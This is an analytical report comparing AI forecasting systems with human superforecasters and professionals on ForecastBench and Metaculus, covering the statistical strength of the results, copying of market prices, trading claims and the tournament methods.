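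The July announcement concerned the tournament leaderboard, where the institute could not statistically distinguish Cassi's best system, two xAI entries or one Google DeepMind entry from the superforecaster median. Cassi's system, which combines several models, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time any AI system had done so. An anonymous ensemble was ahead of the superforecasters on those questions too.

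Parity on dataset questions and the near tie overall came earlier than projected. Cassi's lead on market questions came later than March 2026, when the October trend line had projected parity. The trend lines projected when the two scores would be equal, but a system can be statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters while still somewhat behind, so the near tie overall is not quite the projected milestone.

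### How strong the July result is

The institute's one-sided p-values, which assume that the AI system and the superforecasters are equally accurate, are 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Under that assumption, a human lead at least as large as the one over xAI would appear about one time in six or seven. This is weak evidence that the superforecasters are still ahead of xAI and Google DeepMind. For Cassi, there is almost no evidence either way.

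All four tests use the same human forecasts, so they are not independent. If the superforecasters were lucky in 2024, all four AI systems look worse than they are, and bad luck would have the opposite effect.

Cassi's lead on market questions is also small. The lead first appeared on 29 June 2026, 50 days after the 10 May round that the entry is named after, so Cassi was ahead from the first day it could be ranked. It was still ahead on 11 August, when its average score measured against the market price was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173, a difference of 0.0047. The intervals that Dominus computed for the two scores imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that difference, more than twice the lead.

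A different outcome on one question could have reversed the order, because the superforecasters' market score is based on 57 resolved questions. In the example above, with a price of 40% and a forecast of 20%, the forecaster's score on that question changes by 0.40 depending on the outcome. Averaged over 57 questions, that is a change of 0.007, which is more than Cassi's lead.

Cassi's score also looks high for its date. The best AI entry in April was about 0.002 worse than the market price, so Cassi's entry, submitted less than a month later, beat that entry by about 0.024. Bastani and colleagues had estimated that the best models improved by 0.015 a year on market questions. Cassi may have made a real advance, since it had recently refined how its system gathers and uses information, but a jump that big probably includes some luck.

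The market questions matter so much because they make up half of the overall score. In the superforecasters' average, the 57 resolved market questions weigh as much as the 521 resolved dataset forecasts, so each one counts about nine times as much. Even 521 overstates the number of independent forecasts. The human question set had 200 questions, 90 of them market questions, so the dataset forecasts must come from about 110 questions, each with several dates. If inflation has risen after one month, it has probably risen after three months too, so the second forecast adds little new information.

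The institute cautioned that the results fit parity better than an AI lead and may shift as more questions resolve. A November paper from the institute, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), was more cautious than the July headline, stating that AI forecasters "are approaching the best human forecasters".

### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment has been the main critic of the parity claim. It had no part in designing the study, and it would lose business if customers thought AI forecasts were as good as the superforecasts it sells. In July, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* responded to the institute's announcement by arguing that AI systems were being compared with a human group that had stopped forecasting two years earlier.

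The institute accepts much of this and says that its statistical extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Bastani and colleagues had already acknowledged that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, and that people might forecast better with the help of language models. The result shows that current AI systems are about as good as superforecasters were in July 2024, but not how they compare with superforecasters who have the tools of 2026.

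The age of the superforecasters' forecasts doesn't necessarily favor the AI systems, however. On market questions, each group is measured against the market price at the time of its forecasts. Matching the superforecasters' 2024 margin over the market takes more skill now if prices have since become more accurate, for instance because more traders use AI, and less skill if prices have become less accurate. Nobody has measured which has happened.

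Dominus tested another possible bias. Most forecasters do better against the market when the price is close to 50% than when it is close to 0% or 100%, so the side with more uncertain questions would have an advantage. The superforecasters answered questions from one round, while AI entries have answered up to 3,076 market questions from 33 rounds. Dominus reweighted the superforecasters' questions to match the wider pool, using the pattern found among strong forecasters. Their score moved from −0.0173 to −0.0179, a change too small to matter.

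Good Judgment also complains that the 39 people worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", whereas its own superforecasters discuss questions and revise their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, the academic study that first identified the superforecasters, found in randomized research that teams do better than individuals. An earlier version of the complaint overstated the point by saying that participants did not work in teams at all. According to Karger and colleagues, each person first forecast 20 questions individually. About halfway through the nine days, participants moved to a group stage where they could read one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer further questions.

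The groups were small, though, with at least three forecasts per question and about eight on average. Good Judgment says that even its most basic commissions involve 16 or more people per question. Doubling the number from eight to 16 would probably have helped only a little. If the forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.3, it would cut the variance of the average's error by about 11%, and it would not change the part of the Brier score that comes from chance. Longer discussion and professional review could help more, but how much they would help on these questions is unknown.

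The objection that superforecasters could not update their forecasts is weaker. A superforecaster who revises a forecast every week will usually beat one who forecasts once, but AI entries on ForecastBench also forecast once per round, and they could update more easily than people could.

When Bastani and colleagues posted the October results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare a single model with the median of a crowd. This objection applies to GPT-4.5 but not to Cassi's system, which is itself an ensemble.

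### Whether the questions favor machines

Good Judgment also argues that ForecastBench uses the wrong questions. Dataset questions have long records and clear base rates, which suit a program that can look up a lot of data quickly. The institute agrees that language models may have an advantage there, so it gave more weight to Cassi's lead on market questions, which often need judgement about new and unusual events.

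Good Judgment replied that some market questions are effectively dataset questions. It gave two examples from the institute's footnotes: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports statistics are useful for the first and climate records for the second. But two examples don't show how common such questions are, and neither side has published a count. With a count, the market score could be split into questions with a data series behind them and questions without one.

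The institute has published the types and sources of its dataset questions, so developers can now tune their systems to them, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time in 2024. Good Judgment compares this to an open-book exam. The comparison is fair for the 17 entries on the preliminary board, since a developer can study years of riot counts or share prices and learn how often each template resolves Yes. That would be real skill at such questions, but it might not carry over to others. The institute planned to update the dataset questions in autumn 2026.

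It also planned to add questions answered with a range of values. So far every question has had a yes-or-no answer, while Good Judgment says most of its clients need probabilities for several outcomes or for a quantity. Other gaps are harder to fill with real events. Lee and colleagues point out that rare events provide little data, and that no one can observe what would have happened without a policy that was adopted. They built a companion benchmark from simulated cities, strategy games and epidemics, which a researcher can replay 1,000 times from the same starting point to find the true probability of each outcome.

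Another worry is that AI systems get many attempts, since developers submit new entries every two weeks while the superforecasters have one score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a participant in a survey by the institute, published in February 2026, who expected that an entry would eventually beat the superforecasters by chance. By August, 527 forecasters had enough resolved market questions for Dominus to test them. If many of those were slightly worse than the superforecasters, a few would be ahead by luck. Cassi's lead is less likely to be pure luck than an unknown entrant's would be, because an earlier entry from the company had shared the best AI score in March. But Cassi has entered more than one version of its system, and the institute named the leader after seeing the scores.

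The same survey asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Many of the superforecasters who gave early dates also argued that the milestone would mean little, for the reasons above. Headlines about "bullish" superforecasters left this out, as Good Judgment pointed out. Still, AI systems drew level with the superforecasters sooner than any group's median date for beating them, though a clear AI lead would be a stronger result than the one in July.

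Good Judgment says it has not found language models to equal its superforecasters in client projects, but it describes the sample as small and gives no scores. It also cited the Metaculus professionals' "large margin" over bots. That description fits the 2024 and 2025 seasons better than those of 2026, when Wilson reports that the gaps were too small to be significant. Some human forecasters have changed their minds, including Robert de Neufville. He wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in August 2026 he judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that AI systems had come close to top human performance. He works with Preseen, a company that develops AI forecasters, so his interest in the answer is the opposite of Good Judgment's.

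A new superforecaster round would let superforecasters and AI systems answer the same questions on the same day, as in 2024, so comparing them would no longer require a chain of models. Good Judgment expects another single round to "merely reset the clock", because the human forecasts would immediately start to age again. It would prefer a continuing competition with updates, questions from real decision-makers and a public record of every forecast. Even a single round will take time to give a firm answer on market questions, since 33 of the 90 that superforecasters answered in July 2024 had still not resolved two years later.

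## Do AI forecasts add anything to the market price?

A system can score well on ForecastBench's market questions, where Cassi overtook the superforecasters, without making its own forecasts. Entrants on the tournament leaderboard receive the price from each question's own platform, usually ten days old by the deadline. These prices are accurate, so a system that returns them unchanged gets a good score, but its forecasts are useless to anyone who can look up the price.

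Some models copy the market price almost exactly when the prompt includes it. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts from GPT-4.5, the best model in October 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. The model repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Copying also hid how fast models were improving. On market questions, the best models' Brier scores improved by 0.015 a year when the prompt included the price and by 0.036 a year when it didn't. A system with web access could copy more effectively by looking up the current price, and Good Judgment suspects that some entrants do this.

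### The score of a pure copier

Dominus calculated what a pure copier would score. For a forecaster who submits the price from the day forecasts are due, the Brier score equals the difficulty that ForecastBench subtracts from it, so only the average difficulty of all questions remains. On 11 August 2026 it was 0.07694, which gives a Brier Index of

(1 − √0.07694) × 100 = 72.26.

The older price that entrants receive has a Brier score 0.00759 worse, so a forecaster who copies it gets

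(1 − √(0.07694 + 0.00759)) × 100 = 70.93.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copier of the price that entrants receive | 70.93 |
| Copier of the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best entry | 76.6 |

The first two rows come from an experiment in which the institute ran its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Including the price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs. Without it, the models barely beat a constant forecast of 50%. Even when given the price, they would have done better by copying it. In April, when the average difficulty was lower, someone who copied the due-date price would have scored 76.31, ahead of the best AI entry at 75.8.

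Dominus writes under a pseudonym, but readers don't have to take these figures on trust. Bastani and colleagues describe the same difficulty adjustment and ten-day delay, and Kučinskas and colleagues published the index formula. The formula gives 75.58 for the superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173, which rounds to the leaderboard's 75.6.

### How many entries beat the price

Dominus analyzed 423,396 resolved market forecasts and compared 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved questions, against the market. After a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among significant results to 5%, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

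Dominus describes the 442 as worse than "the price they were handed", which overstates the result. The tests use the due-date price, which is newer and more accurate than the one entrants receive, so a system that copied the older price on enough questions could itself be among the 442. It is fairer to compare entries with the copier's score of 70.93. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than that. The other quarter did better, though some of them were probably lucky.

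Cassi's entry (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) beat the due-date price when tested without the correction. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and if none had a real advantage, chance alone would put about two ahead. Dominus argues that the uncorrected tests are still fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, because the benchmark's designers chose them as the human standard before any outcomes existed. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out after seeing mostly the same outcomes that Dominus' test used.

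The superforecasters could also see the market price, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their median forecast still beat the market price on the due date, which was newer than the one they had seen, so they improved on the price they started from.

Copying the price on the question's own platform can't explain Cassi's lead, since even the due-date price scores only 72.26. But Cassi might have found better prices elsewhere. Some of the questions come from the play-money site Manifold, and a system could beat Manifold's price by copying the price of the same question on a real-money market. The leaderboard doesn't show whether Cassi's lead came from this or from original research.

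It is also hard to tell which entries are copying market prices. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price. However, about half of the market questions have a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, and two forecasters who independently consider an event almost impossible will both give it about 1%.

### Information that the price lacks

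Scoring entries relative to the market doesn't solve the problem of entries copying the market price. If all entries answer the same questions, subtracting the market's Brier score shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the July 2024 round, the best of 130 combinations of model and prompt was GPT-4o with the price in its prompt. It scored 0.100, worse than the 0.069 for the price alone.

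*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) tests whether adding a model's forecast improves predictions based on the market price. Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems, fitted a logistic regression that predicts outcomes from the price, then a second that also uses the model's forecast. If the forecast contains information that the price lacks, the second regression assigns a higher probability to the actual outcomes. The paper measures the average gain in the logarithm of that probability. For example, a gain of 0.09 multiplies the probability by e^0.09 ≈ 1.09, which raises 50% to about 55%.

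Adding an input to a regression never worsens its fit to the data used to fit it, even if the input is noise. With N questions, noise produces an average gain of about 1/(2N), or 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.01 for 50. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, Vaticinus Research found that subtracting this amount reduced the average gain for its own models from 0.0046 to 0.0012. The corrected gain for superforecasters was 0.091, about 75 times as large. Newer models did no better than older ones. Putting the price in the prompt improved the Brier score in all 17 model families tested, but the forecasts still added almost no information beyond the price.

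The result for models is based on about 371,000 forecasts and is convincing for the models tested. But most of them had a simple prompt and no news, so there was little reason to expect them to know anything traders didn't. Averaging such models doesn't help much either, since the mean forecast of the models Douven tested had about twice the Brier score of the August 2025 market price. Systems that outside teams submitted to ForecastBench, many of them with search, had an average gain of 0.0040 in the Vaticinus analysis. That gain almost disappears without their best round, and we can infer little from it about the strongest of these systems.

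The figure for superforecasters is less certain. It comes from 23 people in one round, who answered about 28 market questions each. On the same 56 questions, their lead over the models was 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so the true lead could be tiny. Vaticinus Research reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the market price on these questions, while Dominus reports 0.100 on almost the same ones. Vaticinus probably used an older price than Dominus. If so, some of the superforecasters' extra information was just more recent news. Some may also have come from correcting known biases in market prices, which anyone could do.

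### Averaging a forecast with the price

As in any average, a forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still improve on its price if the two make different errors. With weight w on the model and 1 − w on the market, the Brier score of the combination is

w × model's score + (1 − w) × market's score − w(1 − w) × D,

where D is the average squared distance between the model's forecast and the price. A pure copier has D = 0 and adds nothing. Giving the model a small weight improves on the price whenever D is larger than the amount by which the model's Brier score is worse than the market's.

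Alur and colleagues tested this on the set of 322 prediction markets where Bridgewater's system had scored worse than the market price, 0.126 to 0.111 (lower is better). The best combination of the two gave the system a weight of 0.33, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.47, and scored 0.106. These figures imply that D, the mean squared difference between forecast and price, was about 0.044, nearly three times the system's shortfall of 0.015. Forecast and price therefore typically differed by about 21 percentage points, so the system was clearly not copying the price.

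This is the best published evidence that an AI forecast can add to an active market's price, but it comes from a backtest. Leakage is especially harmful here because a leaked outcome is information that the old price lacked. Leaks that revealed the outcomes of about 8% of the questions would account for the whole improvement if the combination neither gained nor lost on the rest. The reassuring leak checks by Alur and colleagues covered only ForecastBench questions, not these 322 markets, where leaks had spoiled their run with gpt-oss-120b.

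On 76 ForecastBench questions, the system could see the market price and scored 0.075, against 0.097 for the market (lower is better). Adding more of the price to its forecast made the score slightly worse (0.079). With so few questions, the fitted weight on the system's forecast could have been anywhere from 0.42 to 1.

Their live test in August 2025 avoided leaks but did not combine the system's forecasts with market prices. The system could not see those prices, yet searching the news moved its forecasts closer to them on 1,750 open markets, reducing the average squared difference from 0.091 to 0.052. Much of what the system found was therefore probably already reflected in the prices.

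Combining AI forecasts with the market price has also helped in a narrower market. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) examined contracts on whether a company will mention a given word on its earnings call. Models forecast better when instructed to treat the market price as a starting point to evaluate, especially when the price was far from both 0% and 100%. Averaging their forecasts with the price improved them further. This was another test on past data, and it covered only one type of contract.

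### Interest rate decisions

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared how well an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters had predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI system matched the market but did not beat it. The system "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for its April 2026 forecast, according to its own explanation, and a week before the September 2025 meeting it started from two market sources. The newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

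The Fed usually meets eight times a year, so the test can have covered only about 14 decisions, too few to detect a modest advantage for either side. It was also a backtest, so later information could have leaked into the forecasts, although the newspaper tried to prevent this. The system's explanations are more informative than its score because they show that it used the market price it was supposed to beat.

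Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on Fed decisions, and supports this with two examples of its own choosing. In September 2025 they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was below 90%. The cut happened, but this is weak evidence of better judgement, because even if the true chance had been 92%, a forecaster who said 100% would have looked better 92% of the time. The second example is stronger. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards no further rate rises, while the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. A system that relies on market prices would have moved with the market.

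### Trading records

A system can make money in a market without a noticeably better Brier score than the market's. Suppose it copies the price on 95 of 100 questions, and on the other five it correctly estimates a 60% chance when the price is 50%. Its expected Brier score is only 0.0005 better, far too little for ForecastBench to detect. But on those five questions, it can pay 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, for an average return of 20% before fees.

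Company founders make the most striking claims. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) reports a claim by Preseen's founder that the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. If that is true, it was probably not luck, because a bettor with no advantage has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing it. FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. Alexander believes both claims but says the second could be luck.

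Even genuine profits don't prove that an AI system has better judgement than the best human forecasters. Alexander points out that a person might need hours to find a mispriced market and could then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected. An AI system can search hundreds of markets a week. The Preseen founder said the company could not repeat the result, because its AI had already taken most of the easy profits and similar systems were now competing for the rest. This suggests the profits came from small, neglected markets, where prices are least accurate.

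Prophet Arena is a live benchmark that tests models on prediction market questions. Two versions of the abstract for its paper, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, emphasize different findings. One reports that many models struggle to match market forecasts, partly because they take in new information more slowly than the market does. The other highlights small calibration errors and "promising market returns". Both can be true, since a model can be well calibrated but less informed than the market, and it needs to find only a few mispriced contracts to make a profit.

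High returns can come from a single long shot. The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes a bet on Toronto's football club, which OpenAI's o3-mini gave a 30% chance of winning when the market price was 11%. Toronto won, and the bet returned nine times the stake. Even if the market price was right, such a bet would pay off about one time in nine, so only a long series of them could show whether the model forecast better than the market.

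Developers sometimes compare their models with other models instead of the market. Lightning Rod Labs reports that Foresight-32B made more profit than every other language model in its live Polymarket test. That ranking doesn't show that its forecasts were better than the market price.

*PredictionMarketBench* (2026) backtested trading agents on four sets of Kalshi contracts. An agent based on the small model gpt-4.1-nano lost 2.77% of its money, while one that traded at random lost 0.13%. A simple rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average gained 1.67%, nearly all of it from Bitcoin contracts. Because gpt-4.1-nano was weak by 2026 standards, the test doesn't show how a leading model would do.

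*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stock-trading system designed around language model analysts. From March to August 2026, its account, which traded with simulated money, gained 34.5%, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. But the account ran on the system's fixed fallback rules instead of the language models' analysis, so the gain is not evidence that AI forecasts beat the market.

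## How do AI bots fare against professionals and crowds on Metaculus?

Metaculus runs the other large live test of AI forecasting. Its bots and professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions within the same few days, so they can be compared directly, without the chain of older models that ForecastBench uses. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. In 2024 and 2025, the Pros clearly won three seasons out of four, but in 2026 the two sides have been too close to separate. Bots have also climbed the rankings of the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, though a high rank there is weaker evidence of skill.

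### How a tournament works

The tournaments began in 2024 as the AI Benchmarking series, and Metaculus renamed the project in February 2026. Its *FutureEval* overview describes three parts: bot tournaments, human baselines, and a leaderboard of models that all receive the same prompt.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season, which ran from 7 January to 15 April. Metaculus released a new question every two hours and closed it after 90 minutes. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. A little over half had yes-or-no answers, and the rest asked for a number or a choice among several options. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions and scored the remaining 297.

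The Pros answered 99 of those 297 questions. Metaculus drew the 99 at random from each week's list, with some limits to spread out the work. The Pros had three days for each question, a day more than in 2025, and the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes. Only forecasts standing at closing time counted, so a bot could read slightly later news than a Pro who had finished early. Some tournament questions also ran on the main Metaculus site, where a bot could in principle have looked for a public forecast, but the Pros' own tournament was private.

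The bot team consists of the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer. In spring, Cassi's bot finished sixth in the whole tournament but missed the team because it had done less well on these qualifying questions. The team also lacked four of the ten bots that did best on the 99 questions shared with the Pros. Picking the team by scores on those 99 questions would have made it look stronger than it was, since part of the top bots' success on them was luck.

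Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. On multiple-choice questions, Metaculus takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. On numeric questions, it averages the members' probability curves. More than one of the ten bots can come from the same developer, as with Preseen's two on the spring team.

Metaculus has also had to close a loophole in numeric questions that can only have whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month. A bot can raise its score by putting all its probability on whole numbers and none in between, without knowing any more about aircraft deliveries. A person drawing a curve on a screen can't easily do the same, so Metaculus converts such questions to a format with separate outcomes. Bots also escape the penalty for their very worst numeric forecasts, because the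 software rejects any that put almost no probability inside the permitted range.

### Six seasons of results

The table shows the bot team's head-to-head score against the Pro team in every season with a published comparison, which excludes fall 2025. The last column converts each score into the probability that the bots gave, on geometric average, to the actual outcomes where the Pros gave 50%.

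| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' probability where Pros gave 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 45% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 46% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 42% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (implied by p = 0.935) | 49.9% |

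The first four seasons show why a few results shouldn't be read as a trend. Metaculus headlined its report for the fourth quarter of 2024 with the claim that bots were closing the gap. Four months later, it headlined the next report "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". The intervals for the four seasons overlap, and Metaculus pointed out that the bots' true score might have been about −15 all along.

The bots were probably improving during that time anyway. Metaculus kept a simple bot based on GPT-4o in every tournament, with only small changes to its prompt and news source, and it fell from 4th of 55 bots to 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. A similar bot based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also fell, though less steadily. Ranks are a rough measure because the number and quality of entrants changed each season, but these declines suggest that newer bots were better. The Pros kept their lead partly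 because they were improving too, and partly because Metaculus introduced numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025, which were difficult for bots.

The bot team gained 18.8 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, even though the Pros had an extra day for each question. The gain is about four times the standard error of the difference between the two seasons, too large to be noise. The team's membership also changed. In the second quarter of 2025, three of its ten members were Metaculus' own simple bots, but none of them qualified in spring 2026.

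The two teams also disagreed less on individual questions. Judging by the width of the intervals, their scores on a single question typically differed by about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 18 points in spring 2026. A 42-point difference separates forecasts of 60% and 39%, and an 18-point difference separates forecasts of 60% and 50%. The summer interval is wider again, so the two teams may just have happened to agree on the spring questions.

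### How large a gap could remain

The summer result alone is compatible with anything from a Pro lead of 6.5 points to a bot lead of 6. Combining the two seasons of 2026, with more weight on the more precise spring result, gives an average of about −1.0 and an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. At the lower end, the bots would give the actual outcomes 48% where the Pros gave 50%, and at the upper end 51%. This interval excludes the large deficits of 2025 but not a modest lead for the Pros. The calculation assumes that the gap was the same in both seasons, although both teams may have changed between them.

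More seasons will narrow the range slowly. The earlier estimate was that confirming a gap of 1.25 points would take 800 questions, or about eight seasons like the spring one. At three seasons a year, that is more than two and a half years, and by then the bots would be using very different models.

In spring, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, which seems to favor the Pros more than the average score does. If each side were equally likely to win each question, a result like this would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. But Metaculus found that the bots' wins were often larger, and under logarithmic scoring a side can win most questions and still be less accurate. If the true chance of an event is 90%, and the bots forecast 90% and the Pros 95%, the Pros gain 5 points when the event happens and lose 69 when it doesn't. They win nine questions out of ten but score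 2 points worse on average. The average score is the fairer comparison, because the 64% figure might reflect better judgement or only bolder forecasts.

### Teams and individuals

Individual Pros have kept more of their lead than the Pro team has. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually on the shared questions, Pros took all of the top ten places in the second quarter of 2025, nine in spring 2026, and six, including the top four, in summer 2026.

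In the spring ranking, the ten Pros averaged 22.6 points per question, according to Metaculus's published figures, with the best at 25.3 and the weakest at 18.6. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5, about 2 points below the average Pro. Preseen-Atlas averaged 19.3, and both finished ahead of the weakest Pro. Each of these averages has an interval of about 6 points or more on either side, so the order of neighbors in the table is largely luck.

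The ranking uses total scores, so it also depends on how many questions a forecaster answers. Preseen-Chestnut, the company's other bot, averaged 23.2 points, a higher average than six of the ten Pros had, but finished 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its interval runs from 11 to 35, so the high average could easily be luck. A user who needs a forecast on every question also has reason to prefer a bot that always answers.

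Part of the drop from nine places to six between spring and summer may come from a larger field of bots rather than from progress in their forecasting. The number of bots rose from 173 to 274, according to Wilson, while the number of Pros stayed at ten. A larger field has more chances to produce a lucky high scorer. The team comparison doesn't have this problem, and it showed no significant change over the same period (p = 0.784).

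The individual ranking is more relevant to someone choosing between one commercial bot and one professional, and in spring the typical Pro was still ahead of nearly every bot. For someone who can afford several of each, the team comparison is more useful, and the teams are now about level. Running ten bots is also much cheaper than hiring ten Pros for three days, though the published comparisons leave out cost. Students and hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in spring, so strong results did not require a company's budget.

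The spring questions also all resolved by May 2026, at most a few months after the forecasts, so the near tie doesn't show how bots would compare on forecasts made years ahead.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a regular contest on the main site, open to anyone, in which bots and people compete on the same leaderboard. It has far more human participants than the Pro comparison, but most are not professionals.

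Metaculus entered its simple bots in three Cups, with these results:

| Cup | Model behind the bot | Place among all entrants | Place among regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

Regular forecasters are those who answered more than 75% of the questions. The two right-hand columns differ widely because most entrants answered few questions and had little chance of a high total. A place in the top 3% of 1,130 entrants therefore partly reflects low participation. Among regular forecasters, the bots finished in the middle or the lower half. Metaculus concluded in May 2026 that bots were competitive with active forecasters but not with the best.

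Bots with more elaborate scaffolds have done much better. A Preseen bot came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, during the summer Cup, de Neufville counted five AI systems in the top ten. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, two people followed with 621 and 588, and bots from Cassi and Mantic were fourth and fifth. When the Cup ended in September, AI systems held first and second place. No AI system had won before, the news agency AFP reported in October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

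The Economist's headline on 16 September was "Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters". Alexander cites that report as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance, but the Cup better supports the headline's narrower claim.

Astral Codex Ten notes that a single Cup has too few questions, about fifty, to show which entrant is the best forecaster. In the spring bot tournament, which had 297 questions, the intervals around the top ten bots' average scores were about 8.5 points wide. If scores in the Cup vary as much from question to question, the interval over 50 questions would be about 21 points wide, or 500 points either way on an entrant's total. The gap between two entrants who forecast alike is less uncertain, because luck affects their scores in similar ways. But even with a correlation of 0.8 between their scores, the gap would be uncertain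 by about 330 points either way. On 20 August, only 128 points separated first place from fifth.

The order at the top is therefore weak evidence. Suppose the ten leaders on that date had been equally good, five of them people and five AI systems, and had finished in random order. AI systems would have taken the first two places 22% of the time. The order also changed late in the contest, when at least one AI system overtook the two people who had been second and third in August.

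The number of AI systems near the top is better evidence of AI forecasting skill than which one won, because one mediocre bot could easily reach the top ten by chance, but five are much less likely to. Strong bots have now placed high in two consecutive Cups, against a human field that included many practised forecasters. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, nevertheless describes the Cups as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

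Another weakness is that people and bots in the Cup may copy other forecasters. On its main site, Metaculus at first hides the community forecast on each question and reveals it later. It often scores participants at the reveal, before anyone can copy the community median. When it scores forecasts over a question's whole lifetime, an entrant can move to the median after the reveal and benefit for the rest of the period. Bots in the FutureEval tournaments have much less opportunity to do this.

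The people in the Cup can use AI too. According to de Neufville, top forecasters already rely on it to find information and add to their own analysis. A person's place in the Cup may therefore reflect both human and machine work, which makes the bots' success more impressive but also means the Cup can't measure how well people forecast without AI.

De Neufville writes that for one Cup question, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic documents published by Ethiopia's election board, and for another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Few people would put this much effort into one question out of fifty, so some of the bots' advantage probably comes from thorough research.

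### Single models and the community forecast

The third part of FutureEval is the model leaderboard, which runs major models as simple bots on most open Metaculus questions. The scale sets GPT-4o at zero and includes the Pros and the community median as human benchmarks. In May 2026, Metaculus reported that the best single models were close to the community median but about 16 points behind the Pros. That gap was about as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1.

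The community median is hard to match. It now averages 14.8 points against other Metaculus users on the main site, up from 12.9 in the mid-2025 figures. To match it, one model with one short prompt would have to forecast as well as a large and experienced crowd does collectively.

The community median becomes less useful for developing bots as the models approach it. Metaculus tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring the model's forecasts closer to the community's. The new prompt did this better than the original but scored lower in the live fall 2025 tournament, averaging 2.76 points per question to the original's 4.71 over about 350 questions. Metaculus suggests several explanations, such as outdated community forecasts, but hasn't tested them. The result suggests that tuning can make a bot agree more with the crowd without making it better at predicting events.

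In the same May report, Metaculus extended the models' past progress in a straight line and projected that simple bots would overtake the Pros around June 2027. At 0.9 points a month, a gap of 16 points takes about 18 months to close. June 2027 therefore fits if the count starts around the end of 2025, which is reasonable because the chart plots each model by its release date. Metaculus gave three reasons why the date could be wrong:

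- Progress might speed up or slow down.
- The Pros use language models too, so the human standard is rising.
- Better scaffolds add to the gains from better models.

The Forecasting Research Institute had projected November 2026 from ForecastBench results, but the two dates are based on different questions and different bots. People write all of Metaculus' questions, and its simple bots read the news, while the ForecastBench models behind that projection did not.

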